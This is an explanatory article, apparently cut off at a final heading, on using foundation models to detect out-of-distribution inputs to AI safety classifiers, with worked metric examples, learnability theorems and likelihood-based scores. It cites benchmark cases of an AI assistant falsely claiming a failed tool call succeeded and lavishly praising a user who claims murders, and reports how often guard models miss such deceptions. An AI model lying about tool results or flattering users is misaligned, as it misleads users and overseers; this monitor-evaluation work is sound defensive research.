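# Using foundation models to detect out-of-distribution inputs to safety classifiers

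## What out-of-distribution detection is, and what a foundation model brings to it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. It matters for safety classifiers, which sort text or images into acceptable and harmful, because a classifier labels every input, and a label on an unusual input looks the same as a label on an ordinary one.

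*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks an AI assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The assistant calls the function that adds tasks, and the call fails, but the assistant tells the user that the task was added. A guard model, which is a safety classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe, labels the conversation safe. Function calls in its training data always succeeded and were always labelled safe, and the guard model generalised this label to all function calls. An out-of-distribution detector, which measures only how far a conversation is from the training data, flags the conversation.

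The example makes the detector look more effective than it is. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of failures absent from their monitors' training data, and 1,458 of its conversations contain this sort of deception about tools. With the alarm set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, one of their guard models caught 90.8% of the harmful conversations that resembled its training data but only 0.6% of the tool deceptions. Adding a detector raised the 0.6% to 2.7%, which still left about 97% of the tool deceptions undetected.

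### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data, meaning the data used to fit the classifier or the detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The reference data need to be specified every time, because a large model has usually seen far more data than the classifier built on it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for image models, "ID" refers to the data of the task at hand, whatever the model saw in pretraining. A language model trained on much of the web has surely seen text about people lying about software errors, but the guard model in the example had never seen such a lie labelled "unsafe".

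*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given sketches of dogs. In semantic shift, the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes and P(X) changes with it, as when someone uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Most work on images aims to detect only semantic shift, because a good classifier should be able to label the sketches correctly but has no correct label to give the selfie. The paper allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to refuse any input that departs from its training data.

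Safety classifiers don't quite fit this scheme. A guard model has two labels, and every conversation, however odd, is either safe or unsafe. The equivalent of a new class is a new kind of harm within the "unsafe" label. Unlike the selfie, which has no correct label among the foods, the lie about the to-do list has a correct label that the guard model failed to assign.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the reference data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual division into far-OOD inputs, which come from a different domain than the reference data, and near-OOD inputs, which come from the same domain but a different class. For a classifier of toxic comments, a school mathematics problem is far-OOD. For a classifier fitted on one category of harmful answers, another category is near-OOD and much harder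 to distinguish from the reference data.

The mathematics problem is harmless, and Abbas and colleagues want to detect such inputs so that the inputs can skip the harm filter, which costs money and isn't useful for arithmetic. Unfamiliarity and harm are different properties, and all four combinations occur: an insult of a well-known type is familiar and harmful, while a polite question in a language absent from the reference data is unfamiliar and harmless. Feng and colleagues tested the latter case by machine-translating safe conversations into Swahili. A guard model alone flagged none of them, but combined with a distance-based detector it flagged 98.4%.

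*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does not keep the two properties apart. It models only safe prompts and treats any strong deviation as a threat, arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work and are therefore OOD by definition. That is plausible for a request in a cipher but much less so for a dangerous question in plain English, and the paper's results are uneven in roughly this way. One version of the detector had to flag 2.0% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the messages in OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, but 87.6% to catch 95% of BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers sorted by type of harm.

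A detector of either sort reduces each input to one number, the OOD score, which rises as the input looks less like the reference data. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system refuses inputs that score above it or sends them to a human reviewer or a stricter check. The threshold sets the system's safety margin, which is the gap between the inputs it may decide without further checks and those on which its error rate is unknown. Developers measure a classifier's errors on test data, which reveals little about its errors on other kinds of input. Lowering the threshold leaves the classifier fewer of these unfamiliar inputs to decide without further checks, but causes more interruptions.

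### What self-supervised training supplies

The OOD score that takes the least computation comes from the classifier itself. According to Yang and colleagues, research on OOD detection began with the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its most likely class, and treated a low value as a sign of an OOD input. But these probabilities sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these", so a food classifier may well give a selfie a 97% probability of being a dumpling. The reverse error also happens, since a picture of a dish halfway between two known dishes gets a low maximum even though nothing about it is foreign to the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this whole family of methods confuses uncertainty about the label with coming from another distribution,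 and that methods that measure distance in a supervised classifier's features make a similar mistake. They conclude that the resulting errors are irreducible, even with larger models and more data.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data, mostly by self-supervision, and can be adapted to many tasks. Early examples are the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes self-supervision as learning from raw, unlabelled data by predicting missing information or structure, so developers don't have to annotate the data.

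In language models the missing information is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of T tokens gives a probability for the whole text,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

and drawing tokens one at a time from the same probabilities produces new text. For images, a common exercise hides square patches of a picture and has the model fill them in from what remains visible. CLIP learned in a third way, from pictures with captions. Contrastive training, as engineers call it, moved the internal representation of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so that a picture of a dog ended up near the words "a photo of a dog".

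To perform well, a foundation model has to encode a great deal about its inputs, including their language, subject, style and layout. These internal representations are called features. A small classifier trained to separate toxic comments from harmless ones can lose any information that doesn't help with that distinction. Feng and colleagues suspect that something similar happens even in large guard models, because conversations of a kind new to the guard model often landed among familiar ones in its internal representation. A small classifier also doesn't estimate p(x), the probability of the input itself. It learns only the probability of a label given an input, so it can't generate examples. Among foundation models, a language model provides features, probabilities and samples, while CLIP by itself provides only features.

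Engineers use this material in three ways. Density estimation gives a high OOD score to inputs that a model of the reference data assigns low probability. Reconstruction hides, compresses or corrupts part of an input, uses a model to restore it, and treats a poor restoration as a sign that the input is OOD. Data generation uses a model to write or draw stand-in outliers, or extra examples of rare kinds, for training a detector or classifier. Abbas and colleagues generated their data by prompting the language model Llama 3 70B.

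Foundation models are also fallible. Li and colleagues find that density estimation and generative models have fundamental limits. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cautions more generally that foundation models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data", and that they too can be confident and wrong on rare or adversarial inputs.

### How to measure a detector

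Papers report a detector's quality using a few metrics, and a toy example shows how they relate. Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, five ID and five OOD, and the scores run from 1 to 10.

| OOD score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Five OOD and five ID inputs make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The OOD inputs that score 5, 6 and 7 each rank above four ID inputs, and those that score 9 and 10 rank above all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 12 + 10 = 22 pairs, and the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5. AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds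 that nobody would use in practice.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer than AUROC to what an operator cares about. The operator sets the threshold to give a tolerable number of false alarms, then counts how many bad inputs score above it. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 for safe ID conversations, where S(x) is the score, and report P(S(x) > t) for the unsafe ones. The toy set has only five ID inputs, too few for a 1% rate. If no false alarms are allowed, the threshold has to be 8, and the detector catches only the inputs at 9 and 10, a recall of 40%. If one false alarm in five is allowed, the threshold drops to just above 4, and recall rises to 100%. The single ID input at 8 causes this difference, which the AUROC of 0.88 doesn't show. Real systems operate at low false positive rates, because even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms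 a day in a service with a million safe conversations a day.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class. Papers disagree about which class is positive, so their FPR95 values may not be directly comparable.

Abbas and colleagues and Lu and colleagues fix the true positive rate at 95% on ID inputs, so a "false positive" is a miss, an OOD input that passes as ID. With only five ID inputs, 95% means all of them, so the toy detector must accept everything up to a score of 8. It therefore also accepts the OOD inputs at 5, 6 and 7, and FPR95 is 60%. (Lu and colleagues nonetheless call these misses "false alarms", an easy mistake to make.) Ganguly and colleagues instead require the detector to catch 95% of harmful prompts, so a "false positive" is a safe prompt that it flags. If all five OOD inputs in the toy set are harmful and all the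 ID inputs are safe, the detector must flag everything from 5 upwards. It then also flags the ID input at 8, and FPR95 is 20%.

The same detector, with the same ten scores, can have an FPR95 of 60% or 20% depending on the convention. Figures in Abbas's convention can be converted to recall. Accepting 95% of ID inputs is the same as flagging 5% of them, so FPR95 equals one minus the recall at a 5% false positive rate. Converting figures in Ganguly's convention requires the full list of scores.

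Labels affect the measured results as much as conventions do. Suppose the input at 9 is one of the harmless Swahili conversations. The toy system was right to flag it as unfamiliar, and it detects unfamiliar inputs exactly as well as before. But if we score the system on detecting harm, there are now four harmful inputs and six safe ones, so its AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.75 and its FPR95 in Ganguly's convention rises from 20% to 33%.

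Published results vary greatly with how far the outliers are from the reference data. Abbas and colleagues used one harm category of BeaverTails as reference data and trained a classifier on real outliers, an ideal that deployed systems can seldom match. By their convention, its FPR95 was 0.23% when the outliers were school mathematics problems and 50.56% when they came from other harm categories of BeaverTails. An FPR95 therefore means little without a description of the outliers.

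The form of a classifier's output can also distort the comparison. In tests by Ganguly and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 3 has an FPR95 of 100% on the hate-speech set HatEval, mostly because it answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Such a classifier has a single useful threshold, and if it catches fewer than 95% of harmful prompts there, it can reach 95% only by flagging everything. When Ganguly and colleagues used the probability behind the same model's verdicts instead of the verdicts, its FPR95 on HatEval fell to 48.6%.

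## Deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar

An OOD score measures how much an input differs from a set of reference data, so someone must choose that set first. One candidate is the foundation model's pretraining data, which may cover much of the public web. Another is post-training data, the far smaller set of examples that developers use later to teach a model to follow instructions or to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones.

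Feng and colleagues chose post-training data as the reference for what counts as unfamiliar. They concede that some failures in their benchmark are not OOD relative to pretraining text, but argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training. Almost nothing would look unfamiliar compared with the web. Developers train off-the-shelf guard models on vast safety datasets, so outsiders would struggle to find a failure that is new to these models. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They had a language model check samples of the training data for those failures. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of these were false positives.

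Their detectors use only the safe part of this training set as the reference, so the score measures how unfamiliar an input is compared with the safe examples alone. The detector may therefore flag a common type of insult even though the guard model was trained on it. This does little harm, since the guard model should flag the insult anyway. But a developer who wants the score to show whether the guard model was trained on similar inputs should include the unsafe examples in the reference data.

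Ganguly and colleagues chose reference data unrelated to any particular classifier, taking about 40,000 safe examples from three public collections of instructions. They report that a detector fitted on English text performs almost equally well in more than 14 languages. For each benchmark, though, the harmful prompts come from the benchmark and the safe ones from the held-out part of their corpus. A detector that flagged every foreign-language prompt would also do well on this test, so the result doesn't show how many harmless foreign-language prompts the system would interrupt.

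### Prompts, responses or whole conversations

The developer also has to decide how much of an exchange to score. In one of Feng and colleagues' test conversations, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and asks whether the assistant is proud, and the assistant replies with lavish praise. The prompts in this test set come from the same distribution as the training prompts and only the answers are unusual, so a detector that read only prompts would do about as well as chance. A detector that read only answers can miss those that are unusual only in context, such as "the task has been added" after an error message.

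Feng and colleagues score whole conversations, which can hide a few unusual tokens. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens. Ten unusual tokens in the last answer each have a negative log-probability of 8, and the other 390 each have 2. The average over the conversation is (390 × 2 + 10 × 8)/400 = 2.15, hardly above the normal 2. If the last answer is 40 tokens long, the average over that answer alone, with each token still conditioned on everything before it, is (30 × 2 + 10 × 8)/40 = 3.5.

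The benchmark results fit this pattern. Adding a perplexity detector to a guard model raised recall from 49.9% to 58.6% on sycophantic answers, where many words are unusual. Recall fell from 0.6% to 0.1% on lies about failed or missing tools, where few words are unusual. Scoring the last answer in the context of the conversation may be a reasonable compromise, although it would miss an odd request that gets an ordinary answer.

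### Why no detector works against everything

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no learning algorithm can, in general, detect every input that differs from the reference data.

In their setting, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled examples from an ID distribution, with labels 1 to K, and no OOD examples at all. From a family of classifiers H it must pick one that labels ID inputs correctly and gives every OOD input the extra label K + 1. The risk of a classifier h is

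R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is its expected loss on ID inputs, R_out its expected loss on OOD inputs, and α a weight between 0 and 1. Since nobody knows in advance how common OOD inputs will be, the algorithm should do well at every α. OOD detection is learnable, for a given set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, if some algorithm satisfies

E[R_α(A(S))] − inf R_α(h) ≤ ε(n)

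for every pair in the set and every α, with a bound ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. Here "inf" means the lowest risk that classifiers in H can reach or approach.

The algorithm's choice depends on ID data alone, so its expected risk is a straight line in α. To be nearly optimal at both ends, this line must approach the lowest ID risk at α = 0 and the lowest OOD risk at α = 1. Learnability therefore requires what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

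inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) · inf R_in(h) + α · inf R_out(h) for every α.

Overlap between the two distributions can break this condition. Suppose half of the ID prompts ask for recipes and half ask about household chemicals, while half of the OOD prompts ask the same questions about chemicals and half are in cipher. A classifier that accepts everything makes no error on ID prompts, and one that rejects everything makes no error on OOD prompts, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single classifier must either accept or reject the chemical questions. Counting each error as 1, the lowest possible risk is therefore the smaller of α/2 and (1 − α)/2, however much ID data is available. At α = 0.5, this is 0.25.

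Fang and colleagues show that if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible, detection is unlearnable for any nontrivial family of classifiers, because some pairs overlap. Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the family has a finite VC dimension (a limit on how intricately it can divide up the inputs), can accept infinitely many inputs as ID, and contains, for each input, some classifier that rejects it. Some arrangements of ID and OOD inputs are then too intricate for any classifier in the family to separate.

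Their positive results all restrict what can happen:

- If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, large enough fully connected neural networks can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, the sample eventually covers the ID inputs and the classifier can reject the rest. This is little comfort for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens.
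- If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, one classifier must come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany them.
- If a gap of at least some fixed distance separates ID from OOD inputs, as in far-OOD detection, then under mild further conditions even a method based on distance to the nearest training examples approaches the best possible risk.

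Near-OOD inputs may overlap with the reference data, and Fang and colleagues say that whether they can be detected is an open question. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these theorems too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one sample size that suffices for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which allows the necessary sample size to vary. Under the weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive. This is a good reason not to take the theorems as proof that any particular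 detector will fail. The weaker requirement doesn't help with the chemical questions, where the obstacle is overlap rather than a shortage of data.

Developers can sometimes reduce the overlap with ordinary inputs by changing what the detector reads. For example, prompts that led to sycophantic answers overlap completely with ordinary prompts, but the overlap is much smaller when the detector also reads the answers.

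### What the reference data leave out

Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion more directly. If a fraction π of inputs are OOD, the odds that an input x is OOD are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = π/(1 − π) · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

The factor containing π is the same for every input, so the ideal ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities. Reference data help estimate the denominator but contain no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues, who write the denominator as p(x), conclude that modeling the ID data is a different task from detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

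They illustrate this with a single number x. ID inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). For example, x could be the length of a prompt, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the OOD inputs could be unusually long jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The developer models the ID data as N(μ,1) and uses the negative log-likelihood as the OOD score, which ranks inputs by (x − μ)². The best fit is μ = 0, so x = 3 and x = −3 get the same score. But the true ratio of OOD density to ID density is exp(2x − 2). An input at 3 is about 55 times as probable under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution, whereas an input at −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the ID distribution.

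The AUROC can be calculated exactly because a random OOD input Y scores higher than a random ID input X when (Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) is positive, and the two factors are independent normal variables. For μ = 0, the AUROC is Φ(√2)² + Φ(−√2)² = 0.855, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). Moving μ to the left improves the detector even though it makes the model worse. The table also shows results for the same detectors when the OOD inputs are unusually short instead, with a mean of −2.

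| Mean of the fitted model, μ | Misfit to the ID data (KL divergence) | AUROC, OOD mean 2 | AUROC, OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

With the OOD mean at −2, the ratio becomes exp(−2x − 2). The best detector reverses, so μ should now go to +∞, even though the ID data hasn't changed. The detector that was best against long prompts ranks short ones as more normal than the ID data, so it does far worse than guessing.

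If OOD inputs in the example were equally likely to centre on 2 and on −2, the best-fitting model, μ = 0, would also give the best ranking, because the ratio would grow with distance from zero in either direction. Scoring inputs by low likelihood therefore assumes, roughly, that outliers are spread evenly over the possible inputs. A developer with no idea what to expect may reasonably accept that assumption, but one who expects long jailbreaks can choose a better score.

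Which inputs count as unfamiliar also depends on how finely the model divides the data into categories. Li and colleagues imagine reference data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that estimates the frequency of each breed makes any dog look 100 times as unusual as any cat. This difference is noise for someone who wants to detect other animals, and a model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would work better. Someone looking for rare breeds would want the finer model. Li and colleagues therefore treat the definition of OOD as the user's choice.

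### Detecting a change or coping with it

A new language, format or topic may leave an input's correct label unchanged. The developer can then aim for a classifier that still works (generalisation) or a detector that notices the change. These aims conflict when one network serves both. Engineers design image classifiers so that moving an object or adding some noise barely alters the prediction. The better they succeed, the less a detector can learn about such changes from the predictions. Training for detection can also damage generalisation. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, teaching a classifier to be uncertain on outliers cut its accuracy on images with covariate shift by over 10%.

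In many uses, Li and colleagues favour generalising to mild covariate shifts, such as noisy photographs or scans from another hospital, over detecting them. Detection makes more sense for inputs from a new class. A separate detector eases the conflict between generalisation and detection inside the network, but people then spend time reviewing inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

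Which inputs count as unfamiliar to a safety classifier should depend on what its developer has measured. Feng and colleagues' guard model flagged no safe Swahili conversations as harmful, either because it coped with the language or because it couldn't recognise harm in it, and the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations to show which. A new language should probably raise an out-of-distribution alarm until the classifier has passed a test on both harmless and harmful examples in it. The same goes for a new format, since the guard model had learnt to treat function calls as a sign of safety. A new topic such as school mathematics seldom needs an alarm just because it is new, though a topic close to a known type of harm may.

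### What to write down before choosing a score

These decisions fit on one page. The page might read as follows for the to-do-list assistant whose guard model missed a lie about a failed function call.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference data | Safe conversations from the guard model's training set, with the version and date |
| What to score | The assistant's last answer, given the whole conversation before it |
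| Should raise an alarm | Failed or missing tools; languages in which nobody has tested the guard model |
| Should not raise an alarm | New kinds of errand; spelling mistakes; languages in which the guard model has passed a test |
| Beyond the detector's reach | Lies about errors that don't appear in the conversation, since these read just like honest answers |
| Test data | Examples of every kind of input listed above, with a check that the kinds meant to raise an alarm are absent from the reference data |
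| Changes | Who may add harmless inputs to the reference data, and after what test |

The page should also say which errors are left to another component. Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong predictions on in-distribution inputs. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is the wrong tool for catching most harmful conversations that the guard model misses even though they resemble its training data.

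The entry on changes needs the most care once the system is running. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data removed most of the false alarms in Swahili. Adding them may well also make the detector less likely to flag harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard model should pass its Swahili test before anyone adds the harmless ones.

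## Scoring an input by its likelihood

Once a developer has chosen the reference data, the most direct way to score an input is to fit a generative model to the data and use the input's negative log-likelihood, S(x) = −log p(x), as the OOD score. Christopher Bishop proposed using density models this way in 1994. Deep networks later made this method practical for photographs, but some of these models assigned higher likelihoods to quite different images than to their own training data. Many of the likelihood scores engineers now use for text and images are attempts to correct that failure.

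### How generative models assign a likelihood

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they multiply the probabilities of successive tokens. The image model PixelCNN does the same with pixel values.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. The flow's designer chooses a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_z. The log-likelihood is then

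log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension with f(x) = 2x, an input at 0 lands at 0, where the Gaussian density is 0.399. The stretching factor is 2, so the density of x at 0 is 0.798. Glow and RealNVP are flows for images.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an input x with random noise ε to give x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where t runs from 0 (almost no noise) to 1 (almost only noise), and a network predicts ε from x_t. The squared errors of these predictions, weighted and averaged over noise levels, make up the diffusion loss L(x). This yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

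log p(x) ≥ R(x) − K(x) − L(x).

R(x) measures how well the least noisy version determines x, and K(x) measures how far the noisiest version is from pure noise. Engineers often use L(x) alone as the OOD score.

A bound can rank inputs differently from the likelihood because the gap between the two may vary between inputs. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) therefore uses the probability-flow ODE, a differential equation that moves each input along a smooth path to a point in a Gaussian distribution. This works like a flow with many tiny steps. The model's log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density at that point plus the total log change in volume along the path, and it is exact except for numerical error.

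### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Bits per dimension, held-out images of the training kind | Bits per dimension, unfamiliar images |
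|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 3.464 | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.958 | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, Glow gave an image of a house number a density about 10^994 times that of a photograph of the kind it was trained on.

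PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and reconstructs it, failed in the same way as Glow on both pairs. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training data. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods.

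*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the negative log-likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers and 0.001 on handwritten digits. Reversing the score would raise both figures above 0.5, but it would also rank random noise as more normal than every CIFAR-10 photograph, because the original score separated the two perfectly.

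### Low variance and simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the failure to variance. Suppose the training data and the unfamiliar data have the same mean. To second order, the unfamiliar data get the higher average log-likelihood when

½ Tr[H (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_training)] > 0,

where the Σ are covariance matrices and H is the curvature of log p at the mean. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data that vary less come out ahead. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Summed over pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. As this account predicts, Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of an image simply by making it greyer.

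Variance predicts the right direction for the effect but probably not its size. A model that treated pixel values as independent Gaussian variables with CIFAR-10's variances would score house numbers higher by only about 270 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while Glow scored them higher by about 2,300. Much of the rest presumably comes from relationships between pixels, since a pixel in a smooth area is easy to predict from its neighbours.

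Serrà and colleagues tested this idea by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, so that images ranged from static to a single flat colour. The likelihood rose at each step. They also estimated the complexity of real images from the size of their losslessly compressed files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, complexity and log-likelihood had a correlation below −0.9 across all their datasets, so the compressed size of an image would have been about as good an OOD score as its likelihood.

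Their repair subtracts complexity from the score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L_c(x),

where L_c(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number costs 2.4 and 2.6. The photograph then scores −1.0 and the house number −0.2. The house number now looks less familiar, because the model's training on photographs gives it less of an advantage over a general-purpose compressor.

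With this correction, Glow's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and on handwritten digits from 0.001 to 1.000. The gains were smaller on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Some of Glow's 0.736 may reflect memorisation, because Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from the training images, and even unseen CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618 against those.

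Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) found that an input's complexity strongly affects the likelihood bound, particularly the terms for low noise levels, and proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for it.

### Dense regions that samples almost never reach

A model can assign a high likelihood to an input that it would almost never produce. Consider a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. The log-density at a point x is ‖x‖²/2 lower than at the origin. A typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, so its log-density is about 1,536 nats lower. Yet about 99.9% of samples lie in a shell between 53 and 58 from the origin, known as the typical set, because the shell has vastly more volume than the region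 near the origin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are to a CIFAR-10 model what the origin is to the Gaussian. Their earlier observation that the model never generated anything like a house number supports this. Their test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, it raises an alarm if

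| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | > ε,

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. Batches of held-out ID data determine ε, for example so that only 1% of them raise an alarm.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, with about 1% false alarms. It needs batches because the likelihoods of single images overlap. Even with 150 images per batch, it caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test could not separate faces from CIFAR photographs because their likelihoods nearly coincided. A safety classifier usually has to decide on one conversation at a time, so the results for large batches are weak evidence of how well the test would work for one.

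Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The origin looks highly unusual by its distance from the centre, but ordinary by the average of its coordinates, which is also close to 0 for typical samples.

### Coordinates and model design

Likelihoods of continuous data also depend on how someone records the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the rule for changing variables: if z = f(x) for an invertible f, then

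p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point x = 0.9 is then nine times as dense as x = 0.1. Recording z = x⁴ instead of x loses no information, but it divides the density by the derivative 4x³, giving 1/(2x²). The point x = 0.1 is now 81 times as dense as x = 0.9. With z = x², all points would be equally dense, so a density score could not rank them.

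Le Lan and Dinh show that an invertible change of coordinates can give each point any density, so even a perfect density model can't guarantee that likelihood will detect out-of-distribution inputs unless there is a reason to prefer the coordinates used. Typicality tests have the same problem because they also rely on density. The argument doesn't show that likelihood will fail in any particular set of coordinates, and it concerns continuous data. A text has a probability rather than a density, and lossless re-encoding doesn't change that probability, although the average log-probability per token still depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

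The typicality experiments give some evidence that the model's design matters too. With three models trained on the same pictures of clothing, the test caught 99% of two-image batches of letters with the VAE, 8% with Glow and 1% with PixelCNN. Li and colleagues, drawing on Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), say that flows trained on raw images focus on correlations between neighbouring pixels rather than on what the image shows.

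These explanations are compatible. Simple images get high likelihoods from models that rely on local detail, and the geometry of high-dimensional space explains how a model can give house numbers a high density without ever generating one. The complexity explanation is the most useful for someone building a detector because it led to a correction that works on single inputs.

### Dividing by a second model

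Serrà and colleagues' correction is an example of a likelihood ratio. In the ideal ratio of p(x | OOD) to p(x | ID), a developer without OOD data can replace the numerator with a stand-in q(x):

S(x) = log q(x) − log p(x).

Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a model of images in general. They set q(x) = 2^(−L_c(x)), where L_c(x) here is the total compressed size of x in bits.

Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second generative model as the stand-in. Serrà and colleagues describe this background model as trained on randomly altered copies of the training data. If both models learn the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio and the score reflects the object in front. The method requires extra training, and the developer has to choose two settings. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) used a local autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from nearby ones, so that local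 detail would cancel in the same way. If p and q are densities in the same coordinates, the factor from a change of coordinates also cancels.

Scoring an input by its likelihood alone assumes that OOD inputs are evenly spread, so that their density q is constant. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that likelihood is the best possible score when this assumption holds. They suspect, but do not prove, that some change of coordinates can always make OOD inputs evenly spread. Finding the right change would presumably require the OOD distribution, which the developer does not have.

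### Likelihood on representations instead of pixels

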